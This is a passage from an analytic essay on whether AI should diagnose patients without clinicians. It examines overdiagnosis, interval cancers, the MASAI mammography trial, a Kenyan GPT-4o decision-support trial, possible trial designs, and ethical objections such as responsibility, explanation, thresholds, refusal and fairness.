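The systems that already make decisions about patients have narrow tasks. LumineticsCore checks people with diabetes only for retinopathy, and ChestLink issues only normal reports. These limits let researchers measure how often each system is wrong, but someone else has to check for other diseases. A patient who is told they have no retinopathy might assume their eyes are healthy and skip an examination that would have found glaucoma.

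Each image-reading system also has a set referral route for patients it does not clear. An eye doctor or a human grader follows up a flagged retina, and a dermatologist follows up a suspicious mole. The general-purpose chatbots in the study by Bean and colleagues had no referral route. They could advise someone to go to hospital, but the person had to recognise that advice among everything else on the screen and act on it.

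These systems can decline a case, as LumineticsCore does when a photograph is too poor. Published accuracy figures often leave those cases out. In the 2018 trial, the software's specificity before adjustment was 89.5% among people who received a result. If the clinic referred all 33 people whose photographs were too poor, 23 more people without the disease would have an unnecessary appointment, and overall specificity would fall to 86.3%. It would be much lower with photographs as poor as those in some ordinary clinics.

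## Whether better detection leaves patients better off

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel and his co-authors argue that human correction is likely to worsen an AI's performance. Owens reports this as an argument that human correction may worsen patient outcomes. Premise 3 connects the two claims, and it can be false even when the AI is clearly better than clinicians at detecting disease.

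### From a finding to a benefit

A patient gains from an extra finding only if the finding is real and the disease would have done harm. Treatment also has to work better now than it would have later, and the patient has to get it. For patients overall to be better off, the gain has to outweigh the harm to everyone else the AI flags.

In an invented example, an AI flags 100 women whom radiologists would have cleared, and 30 of them have cancer. Five of those cancers would never have caused any trouble. Of the other 25, 20 would have been just as curable at the next screening or are already incurable, so an earlier diagnosis could change the outcome for only five women. One of the five never attends her follow-up appointment, which leaves four women better off. Five women have had treatment they didn't need, and 70 have had tests that found nothing. A study that measured only detection would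 report the 30 extra cancers and 70 false alarms, but not how many women benefited or were treated unnecessarily.

Earlier treatment does not always work better. In trials, screening by chest X-ray led to more diagnoses of lung cancer but did not reduce deaths from it. *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials* (Webb, Berg and colleagues, 2024) cites these trials and reports that screening for ovarian cancer did not reduce deaths either. Some patients also drop out between detection and treatment, including several of the young people whom the AI flagged in the ACCESS trial of diabetic eye screening.

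*Mammography*, a set of recommendations from European radiologists on what to tell women about breast screening, estimates the benefits and harms for every 1,000 women screened from age 50 to 69. Screening prevents seven to nine deaths from breast cancer. About 200 women are recalled at least once for a false alarm, 30 of whom have an invasive procedure such as a biopsy. Another four are treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them.

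### Overdiagnosis

Those four women were overdiagnosed, meaning that screening found a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. Overdiagnosis differs from a false alarm because the cancer is real and a biopsy confirms it. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that the woman would have died of something else first. Doctors cannot tell which cancers these are, so they treat them all, mainly with surgery and radiotherapy, and an overdiagnosed woman will probably believe that screening saved her life.

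Researchers disagree widely about how common overdiagnosis is. *Mammography* puts it at about 6.5% of breast cancers, while *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives about 10% to more than 50%, depending on the method. For many years Denmark offered organised screening to only about a fifth of its population, so *Overdiagnosis in organised mammography screening in Denmark* (Jørgensen, Zahl and Gøtzsche, 2009) could compare areas with and without it. Its unadjusted figure for women aged 50 to 69 was 35%. If that were right, the four overdiagnosed women in every 1,000 would become roughly 20. Most people would still think preventing a death matters more than avoiding an unnecessary operation, but the balance between benefit and harm would be much closer.

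Overdiagnosis is a problem for premise 1 as well as premise 3. When a biopsy is the reference standard, every overdiagnosed cancer counts as a correct detection. If two AI systems each found 20 more cancers per 10,000 women than radiologists do, one by detecting dangerous tumours early and the other by detecting harmless ones, their sensitivities would look the same.

Longer survival after diagnosis doesn't show that earlier detection helped a patient, because earlier detection also starts the count sooner. A woman who dies of breast cancer at 70 has survived eight years if doctors found it when she was 62, but only four if they found it when she was 66. Statisticians call this lead-time bias. Webb and colleagues therefore advise against using the number of early-stage cancers to judge a screening test. They prefer the number of advanced cancers, which should fall if screening is catching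 dangerous tumours in time.

A recent English trial shows that detection can improve much more than patients' outcomes. NHS-Galleri offered more than 142,000 people either usual care or usual care plus a yearly blood test that looks for signs of many cancers. With the blood test, screening found about four times as many cancers, but the number of people diagnosed with stage 3 or 4 cancer, which the trial was designed to reduce, was no different. The group offered the test had at least 20% fewer stage 4 cancers in the second and third years, so the test may still save lives, but the researchers will not be able to examine deaths for several years.

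### What interval cancers can tell

Counting interval cancers avoids much of this problem. Women usually discover them through symptoms, so a cancer that would never cause symptoms seldom becomes an interval cancer. If an AI found only harmless extra cancers, the interval cancer rate would not change. Interval cancers also tend to be more aggressive and more often fatal than those found at screening, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*.

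No reader could prevent every interval cancer, meaning a cancer diagnosed between routine screenings, because some show no sign on the earlier images. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the earlier images of 46 women with interval cancers and judged that 41% had shown no sign of disease. An AI marked the correct location in 35%.

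The switch from 2D mammograms to tomosynthesis suggests what to expect from a better detector. Libesman, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interval breast cancer rates for tomosynthesis vs mammography population screening*, pooled ten studies and found that tomosynthesis detected 42% more cancers, or about 24 more per 10,000 screenings. Interval cancers, which surface between screenings, fell by only about three per 10,000, which could be due to chance. When the researchers kept only the studies that compared women from the same place and period, the fall was 5.5 per 10,000 and unlikely to be due to chance. Even by that estimate, fewer than a quarter of the extra cancers would have surfaced before the next screening. The rest would have been found at a later screening or would never have surfaced.

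There is some evidence that fewer interval cancers mean fewer deaths. A low interval cancer rate was among the predictors of a later fall in breast cancer deaths in the original screening trials, according to *Outcome of breast cancer screening in Denmark*. That study also found fewer interval cancers in Copenhagen than on the island of Funen in the early years of screening, and a larger fall in deaths among the women screened there. But the link is not guaranteed. Long, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in Meta-Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*, show how it can break for a similar measure, the number of late-stage cancers. In one of their scenarios, 10,000 people in each group would have these results:

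| | Usual care | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage cancers | 100 | 125 |
| Late-stage cancers | 200 | 175 |
| Deaths from cancer | 160 | 160 |

Screening could move 25 people from a late diagnosis to an early one without preventing any of their deaths, if earlier treatment didn't help them. Several meta-analyses have reported that reductions in late-stage cancers are linked to reductions in deaths across trials, but Long and colleagues found that the usual method of testing for this link is unreliable. When they simulated sets of ten trials in which screening had no effect, the method detected a link 94% of the time.

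### The MASAI trial

MASAI, the largest randomised trial of AI in breast screening, measured interval cancers directly. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or to double reading without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the workflow and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports outcomes over the following two years.

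The software was Transpara, as in the Córdoba trial. It scored mammograms from 1 to 10 and was set to give each score to roughly a tenth of them. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score while reading. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to display these marks only at the end. They were told to recall every woman in the top 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

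| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44.2% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. This is a very good result for detection and workload.

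The effect on interval cancers is much less certain. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers set out to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, and they did, but they did not show that it was lower. The press release, carried by ecancer as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), nevertheless announces a 12% reduction, and Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* calls the trial the first evidence that AI improves outcomes for patients with breast cancer.

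The statistically significant rise in sensitivity is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and overdiagnosed cancers would raise the figure as much as dangerous ones.

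Screening with AI found 76 more cancers and left 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, so, apart from chance, the control group still had 65 more undetected cancers than the AI group (76 minus 11). Some of these will be found at the next screening, up to two years later, and others may never be found. If the AI group has correspondingly fewer cancers in that round, the AI was finding them early, and if it does not, the AI was mostly overdiagnosing.

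In the meantime, the types of tumour give some clues. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not yet spread into the surrounding tissue. Low-grade cancers of the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase, and 12 of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade. Screening with AI also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the control group. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, an expert panel interprets the predominance of small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes as a sign of real benefit. That is plausible, but a harmless invasive cancer would also be small and confined to the breast.

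The number of large tumours is a better guide to whether patients benefit, because finding dangerous cancers early should make large tumours rarer. The table shows the total found at screening and between screenings.

| Tumours over 2 cm | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 44 | 48 |
| Found between screenings | 38 | 48 |
| Total | 82 | 96 |

A fall of 15% is encouraging, though chance could easily explain it. There were also fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive molecular types, 43 compared with 59. All these results favour AI-supported screening, which probably does modest good but has not yet been shown to save lives. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez welcomes the results but notes that the trial did not evaluate long-term outcomes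 or cost-effectiveness.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, unlike in the AI arm of the Córdoba trial, so MASAI did not test AI alone. The study supports replacing the second of two radiologists with AI for more than 90% of women, though Gommers told ecancer that it "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

The trial also gives some idea of what the remaining radiologist did. The software gave 3,800 women a score of 10, but radiologists recalled only 1,110 women in the whole AI group. Even among the 655 women with the highest scores, they recalled only 38.9%, despite their instructions. Hernström and colleagues conclude that radiologists need to make the final decision to keep false alarms low. But an AI working alone could use a higher threshold, and some of the women whom radiologists cleared may have had cancer. Radiologists also recalled 169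 of the 1,110 because of symptoms the women had reported, information the software did not have.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Outside screening, patients' outcomes can become clear within days. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see patients on their own. They randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The tool checked the officer's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it detected a problem.

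Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the tool at its best. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until the tool showed a yellow box with a prompt to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. The boy's treatment depended on every step working, and most of the steps needed a person.

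A panel of family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 of the trial's visits. Officers with the AI were more likely to have recorded an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, an emergency referral or death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

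After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the AI group had slightly more failures before adjustment. The estimate is unreliable because the adjustment reversed its direction. This probably happened because the groups drew on different clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and only 9% of the control group's.

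The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. So the trial rules out a dramatic improvement, but not a smaller one that would matter across a whole country and cost four cents per patient.

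One reason better notes might not have led to better outcomes is that the notes improved more than the care did. Officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so the panel may partly have been grading the AI's writing. The officers' handling of several conditions, including high blood pressure and malnutrition, did not detectably improve. An earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits in the same network found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*, but those results are also based on judgements about the process of care rather than on patients' outcomes.

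The other reason is that officers often did not take the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 cases with a red alert and rated the AI's output as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in about 92%. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% and partly in 57.3%, and the panel judged their decisions about the advice unjustified in 71.6%. Advocates of using AI alone can take this as further support for premise 2, but the trial had no group of patients treated by the AI alone, and the AI's only information was what an officer had written down after examining the patient.

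### Better process and better care

Ranji uses the Kenyan trial to challenge the whole case for using AI alone. Quality-of-care researchers distinguish structure (staff and equipment), process (what clinicians do) and outcomes. He argues that most studies in which AI outperforms physicians measure separate steps in the process, such as choosing a test or following a guideline. Some of those steps are closely linked to patients' health, but hospitals adopted others as quality measures on weak evidence, and such measures often miss things like trust, communication and unintended harm.

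His general point is sound, but he overstates the Kenyan result in writing that the AI did not affect treatment failure. The trial could reliably detect only a halving of treatment failure, so it cannot show that there was no effect.

Advocates of AI can also reply that nobody holds clinicians to this standard. A hospital hiring a newly qualified radiologist checks her training and perhaps her detection and recall rates, which are measures of process. It does not ask her to prove that her readings prevent deaths. If accuracy on a well-understood task is good enough evidence for hiring a person, it is hard to see why it should count for nothing when software does the task.

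Medicine already accepts this reasoning for some tests. Webb and colleagues describe how screening programmes replaced an older test for blood in the stool with a newer one. Trials had shown that the older test reduced deaths from bowel cancer, but no trial had shown this for the newer one. The newer test looked for the same disease in the same way, more people took it, and a positive result was more likely to be right.

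The reply is strongest when the AI finds the same disease that clinicians find. Trials have shown that screening with human readers reduces breast cancer deaths, by about 20% to 30% according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That evidence would also apply to an AI that detects the same cancers at the same stage. It may not apply to the extra cancers that only the AI finds, because these may be slower-growing than the ones in the trials, or already too advanced to cure. An AI that matches clinicians therefore requires less new evidence about its effect on health than one that outperforms them, which is the kind premise 1 describes.

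### Time, waiting and access

Patients could also benefit from AI that is no more accurate than clinicians, if it let them get care sooner or reached people who would otherwise go without. The best evidence comes from diabetic eye screening, where AI in an ordinary clinic gave patients their results directly and greatly raised the share of young people who completed an examination. In breast screening, the benefit depends on how radiologists use the time they save.

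AI saved 48,444 readings in the MASAI trial. If each would have taken a minute, that is about 800 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one radiologist. Gommers says this "might shorten the waiting times for patients" by letting radiologists do other work. The trial counted readings and consensus meetings, not waiting times, so it doesn't show whether waits fell. A hospital could use the hours to screen more women, see symptomatic patients sooner, or leave a vacancy unfilled. If patients are mainly waiting for biopsies, faster reading will not help them, and an AI that recalls more women, as in Córdoba, would lengthen their wait.

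The Kenyan tool did not save time; the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who was not involved in the trial, told Michigan Public that a future version could draft the notes, which might let officers see more patients, or could talk to patients itself. Seeing more patients matters in a region with about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in wealthy countries. But access is only part of the problem. Agweyu and colleagues note that in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions are among people who had already reached the health system.

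### A trial that would test removal

Neither MASAI nor the Kenyan trial can show whether patients do better without a clinician, because every patient in both had one. A direct test would randomly assign patients to AI alone or to a clinician assisted by the same AI, and follow their health. In the AI-alone group, the software would have to make decisions such as whom to recall, without a radiologist reviewing its flags. A third group receiving usual care would show whether either arrangement improves on what patients have now.

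For breast screening, such a trial would have to be very large. If both arrangements truly led to 1.6 interval cancers per 1,000 women, the trial would need about 300,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rate 20% higher with AI alone. Far fewer women were enough in MASAI because its AI group happened to do better than the control group. Detecting a 10% reduction in breast cancer deaths would take about 500,000 women in each group, if three in 1,000 would otherwise die of the disease within ten years. It could also take many years. An early American mammography trial enrolled 62,000 women and followed them for 18 years, according to Long and colleagues, and few developers will still be selling the same software after that long.

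Researchers could make the trial smaller by obtaining verdicts from both the AI alone and the assisted clinician for every patient, then randomly choosing which to follow only when the two differ. When they agree, the patient gets the same care either way and adds nothing to the comparison. This design would save no clinician time, and it would send some women home even though a radiologist suspected cancer. It would be easier to justify if the trial started with cases where nobody knows which verdict is more often right.

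Researchers would do better to begin with a disease that does its damage quickly. If 20% of patients with some emergency condition die within a month, a trial with about 6,000 patients in each group could detect a fall to 18%. It could produce results within a year or two, before the software was out of date. For slower diseases, researchers could test a policy instead of a particular product, letting the software change during the trial as long as each new version first performed as well as the old one on stored cases.

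Partial automation needs a different trial, in which researchers randomly assign only the examinations that the AI would close without a radiologist. A radiologist would read half of them, and the rest would go unread. At the rate in PRAIM, the radiologist would find about 17 cancers in every 100,000 of these mammograms, so even a very large trial would be unlikely to detect any difference in health. The low rate also limits how much patients could be harmed if the software performs as it did in PRAIM. The trial could still measure whether the time saved shortens anyone's wait, which existing studies have not measured.

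## Ethical objections to leaving the clinician out

Even if a trial showed that patients with some disease live longer when the AI decides alone, leaving the clinician out could still be wrong. Patients might be owed a human decision, an explanation or a choice, even if providing it makes detection less accurate. The strength of these objections depends partly on how much the AI takes over. An objection to software that decides every case may be weak when applied to software that decides only the clearly normal ones.

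### Who answers for a mistake

A patient whose cancer was missed by a radiologist can ask the radiologist what happened, but may have nobody to ask if software missed it and no clinician looked. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The objection assumes that somebody should answer for a mistake that harms a patient. But *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* explains that people are usually responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could reasonably have known what might happen. When an AI works alone, nobody seems to meet both conditions for a particular verdict. The developers never saw the patient, nobody at the hospital assessed the image, and blaming software makes no sense. In *When Doctors and AI Interact*, Verdicchio and Perin (2022) hold that only humans can be moral agents, and they oppose full automation in medicine.

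The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman defend a related view in an *Annals of Internal Medicine* commentary, summarised in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but argue that the clinician's lasting role is to accept the risk of acting under uncertainty and answer for the result. Someone who must answer for a decision and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

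Adding a clinician does not guarantee that anyone can really answer for the decision. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied high-profile accidents involving automated systems and found that blame can fall on a person who had little control over what the system did. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

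A radiologist who approves hundreds of AI results at a few seconds each would be in that position. The same would be true of a clinician described in *Diffused responsibility*, who disagrees with an AI's recommendation but follows it because the AI has always been right before. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls the legal scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to leave a physician "holding the bag" when a system the physician has come to trust suddenly fails. Parsons and Rodman themselves exclude this kind of oversight, because they say ownership is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome.

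A hospital is better placed to answer for an AI working alone, because it chose the software, decided which patients to use it on and could have learned how often it was wrong. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* objects that causing a harm is not enough to make someone morally responsible for it. That is true, but a hospital that adopts software with a known rate of missed cancers has also accepted those misses in advance, when it could have chosen otherwise.

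The hospital may be unable to explain why the software missed a particular tumour, but radiologists often can't explain their own mistakes either. *Find the Gap* describes a hypothetical clinician who does not know, even in hindsight, why they made the wrong diagnosis. The clinician must still answer for the mistake, even if only to say that nobody was at fault.

Patients in screening would lose little if the institution were answerable instead of an individual, since a woman rarely meets the radiologists who read her mammogram. A patient who has seen the same doctor for years would lose more. An institution that buys the software becomes answerable only if it investigates missed disease, tells the patients and is willing to withdraw the system. A model law for US states would go further by licensing companies to provide care through AI and giving them a provider–patient relationship with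 the people who rely on it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026).

The responsibility objection therefore rules out full or partial automation when nobody takes responsibility for the mistakes, but it does not require a clinician in every decision.

### Reasons and trust

A radiologist who calls a woman back for more tests can describe the shadow that caused concern. Image-reading AI can often mark a suspicious area, but even its developers may be unable to explain why it gave one image a higher score than another. If patients are owed reasons for medical findings, relying on an AI that gives none wrongs them even when the finding is correct.

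The philosopher Joshua Hatherley argues in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* that patients can rely on an AI but cannot trust it. A burglar may rely on a homeowner to leave at nine every Monday, but he doesn't trust her to. By contrast, a man with a chronic illness trusts the doctor he has seen for 15 years. On the accounts of trust that Hatherley considers, he does so because he believes she has his interests at heart or is obliged to help him. An AI has no goodwill and cannot bear obligations. Losing trust could also affect patients' health, because people who trust their doctors are more willing to seek care, reveal sensitive information and accept treatment.

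Keeping a clinician would not necessarily preserve this trust. Hatherley himself argues that doctors will have a duty to defer to AI if it becomes more accurate than they are. If a doctor only passed on the AI's verdict, the patient would still be relying on the AI.

Hatherley considers trust between individuals and sets aside trust in institutions. Patients can trust a hospital to choose and check its software, much as they trust it to run an accurate laboratory. Mainz (2023) objects in *Medical AI* that Hatherley's conclusion does not follow from every philosophical account of trust. Hatherley quotes the philosopher Alex John London, who holds that trust in a system should depend centrally on how accurate it is compared with the alternatives.

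Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades without being sure why it helps. Test results can also be a better guide than a plausible explanation. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that this theory was wrong.

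The comparison with drugs has limits. A doctor who doesn't know how lithium works can still explain why a particular patient should take it, and can see whether the patient improves. When an AI wrongly clears a scan, there may be no sign of the mistake for months. Knowing what an AI relies on can also reveal faults that measuring its accuracy would miss. In a well-known example, a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. They did die less often, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used those ratings to decide who could go home would have endangered patients with asthma.

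Engineers and auditors can look for such faults without a clinician explaining each result to the patient. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations help people understand a system and justify decisions based on it. In a 2025 review of the debate, Blackman found a compelling case against unexplained AI that acts autonomously, but not against all unexplained medical AI.

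How much an explanation matters also depends on what happens after the result. If an AI recalls a woman after a screening mammogram, further tests will show whether there is a reason for concern. If it clears her, she gets a letter saying that her mammogram was normal, which is all she would normally get after two radiologists had read it. The lack of an explanation is therefore a weak objection to letting AI clear normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. It is a much stronger objection to letting AI diagnose people with symptoms, who may need to hear the reasoning to point out what the AI overlooked.

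### Whose values set the threshold

No amount of accuracy can settle how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more cancer. Suppose that missing a disease is *r* times as bad as a false alarm, and that an AI correctly estimates the probability *p* that a patient is ill. The expected harm of clearing the patient is then *pr*, and the expected harm of flagging them is 1 − *p*. Flagging does less harm when

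p > 1/(1 + r)

| A missed cancer is as bad as | Flag if the probability of cancer is above |
|---|---|
| 5 false alarms | 16.7% |
| 20 false alarms | 4.8% |
| 100 false alarms | 1.0% |

Imagine two women whose mammograms each indicate a 3% chance of cancer. One, whose sister died of the disease, thinks missing a cancer is as bad as 100 false alarms. The other, who has had a painful biopsy that found nothing, thinks it is as bad as 20. The first should be recalled and the second should not, but software with a single threshold treats them the same. Thomas Ploug, a professor of data and AI ethics, makes the related point in the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination* that patients have different values about accuracy, bias and the role of AI in their care, so regulators need to look beyond the safety of the system as a whole.

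But radiologists reading screening mammograms don't ask each woman what she values either. They apply their own unpublished thresholds, which differ between readers. A screening programme that uses AI can publish its threshold for public debate, and could even ask women before screening whether they would prefer a more cautious setting. The values objection is a good reason not to let a company set thresholds without disclosing them, including the one below which software closes a case, but it is a weak reason to have a radiologist read every mammogram.

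The objection is far stronger when the decision is whether and how to treat a disease. If an AI finds the same small prostate tumour in a man of 55 and in a man of 82 with severe heart failure, the younger man may want surgery, while the older one may prefer to leave the tumour alone. Parsons and Rodman argue that such choices have no single correct answer, because they involve deciding which risks a particular patient should accept. Clinical trials also tend to leave out people with several illnesses or unusual circumstances, and a patient's goals may differ from what the trial measured. Good care for these patients often means departing from the technically correct answer.

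This objection is a serious problem for the broader claim in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that AI will outperform physicians at prescribing treatment that follows guidelines. A treatment can follow the guidelines and still be wrong for the patient. But the objection does not show that a clinician has to confirm that a tumour is there.

However, detection and management overlap. After an AI flags a patient, somebody still has to discuss the next step with them. When it clears a patient, the result can also be a decision to do nothing more. That is reasonable in screening, where people have no symptoms and the programme has chosen the threshold with this in mind. But a patient with severe chest pain and a clear scan still needs someone to decide what to do about the pain. The objection therefore applies to removing the clinician from that patient's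 care, but not from reading the scan.

### The right to refuse

Ploug and the ethicist Søren Holm argue that patients should be able to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. Their reasons are that physicians help patients work out what they want, that AI can be biased and opaque, and that people may reasonably worry about what its spread will do to society. A reply, *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020), accepts the right but rejects a defence based on patients' rational interests, because somebody would then have to judge each patient's ideology or religion.

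Many patients seem to want a choice. In the focus groups in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, participants wanted to be able to opt out of AI and to dispute its recommendations. Many respondents to a pilot survey, *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, thought patients should be free to reject AI even if this was unwise. But one respondent worried that asking for consent could shift responsibility from professionals to patients, and others doubted that the choice would mean anything if human readers became worse or disappeared. Neither study shows how many patients would decline an AI reading that was more accurate and faster.

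Patients can refuse a treatment for any reason, but *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* notes that medical professionals normally decide how to process samples and which tests to run. If AI is just another laboratory method, patients have no more claim to a human reader than to a particular piece of laboratory equipment, but they have a stronger claim, at least to be told, if it takes over a judgement they reasonably expect a person to make. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026) argues that radiology patients should know when AI plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis, but not that they should have a veto or a human-only alternative.

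A woman is free to skip screening altogether, which would be worse for detection than having radiologists read her mammogram, so a hospital that might hesitate to offer a less accurate human reading already lets her choose something worse. The human reading may also suit her better. In the NHS study by Kelly and colleagues, double reading with arbitration flagged 13 fewer women with cancer per 10,000 than the AI alone, and about 237 fewer women without cancer. A woman who chooses double reading therefore gives up a small chance of an earlier diagnosis to avoid a larger chance of a false alarm. She should choose it if she thinks a missed cancer is less than about 18 times as bad as a false alarm, but she can make that comparison only if the programme tells her both numbers.

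Her choice also takes up radiologists' time that other patients need. At the rates in the Córdoba trial, a programme in which software alone clears low-scoring mammograms needs about 72,700 radiologist readings per 100,000 women. If 5% of the women asked for double reading without AI, it would need about 79,100, or 9% more. If half asked, it would need about 136,000, nearly twice as many. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* concludes that patients have a weaker claim to refuse when an institution would have to maintain parallel staff or systems for them, and a stronger one when AI threatens their privacy, meaningful human oversight or fair treatment.

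A right to refuse is therefore easier to honour under partial automation, because the programme still employs radiologists who read daily. Under full removal, it would have to keep a separate human service for the few patients who wanted one, and its radiologists might see too few cases to stay skilled. Yet *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* points out that the right is of little use without a clinically reasonable alternative. A cheaper safeguard is a right to have a result checked. Ploug and Holm (2022), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, argue that the second opinion need not come from a physician. A different AI could give it, though two systems that learned from similar images may make the same mistake.

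### Who gains and who loses

Replacing clinicians with AI can raise the overall detection rate but leave some patients worse off. Suppose 10,000 people have a disease, and 1,000 of them belong to a group that was rare in the AI's training data. Clinicians detect 80% of cases in both groups. The AI detects 90% of cases in the larger group and 70% in the smaller one.

| Who decides | Majority cases found (of 9,000) | Smaller group's cases found (of 1,000) | Total |
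|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 7,200 | 800 | 8,000 |
| AI alone | 8,100 | 700 | 8,800 |
| AI for the majority, clinicians for the smaller group | 8,100 | 800 | 8,900 |

Letting the AI decide alone would find 800 more cases, but 100 fewer in the smaller group. It is hard to justify giving those people worse care so that everyone else gets better care, particularly if doctors have often served them badly before. In this example, that trade-off is unnecessary, because sending only the smaller group to clinicians finds more disease in total than using AI alone or clinicians alone. The fairness objection is therefore a reason to automate detection partly rather than fully.

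Real programmes may not be able to separate out the patients for whom the AI does worse. They first have to discover that it does worse for a group, and many studies include too few people from small groups to show this. They also have to identify who belongs to the group. Sorting people by ethnicity could offend them or delay their results, and some patients, such as those with an unusual type of tumour, can't be identified before the diagnosis. Clinicians may also do worse for some groups, and a hospital that tests only its software won't notice.

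Another worry is that AI alone will become the cheap option for people who can't afford a doctor. In a 2026 book, Wachter predicts that physicians working with AI will provide the highest tier of care and that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and his co-authors disagree because they expect AI alone to be better than physicians working with AI.

A health system might use AI alone only for people without good insurance, while wealthier patients pay extra to have a doctor involved. If AI detects disease more accurately without a doctor, the poorer patients would get the more accurate readings, and the inequality would lie mainly in the time and attention that come with a doctor. But the poorer patients would also bear the risk that AI alone is less accurate, in which case they would get worse detection as well.

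For many people, though, the realistic alternative to AI is a long wait or no examination. In the ACCESS trial of diabetic eye screening, most participants would have gone unexamined if the AI had been withheld because richer patients see a specialist. At Johns Hopkins, the patients whom the AI referred were more often African American than those whom primary care doctors referred. This looks like a success for access, but it would also be an early sign of a two-tier service if other patients kept getting fuller examinations. What happens after the AI examination matters more than the examination itself. A poorer patient gains if they then see the same eye doctor as everyone else, but may not if the health system offers the AI because it has stopped paying for eye doctors.

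The prospect of tiered care is therefore an objection to removing clinicians only for the patients with the least power to complain, and to treating a stopgap as a permanent solution. The objection does not apply to removing clinicians from a task that AI does better for everyone.

### The doorman

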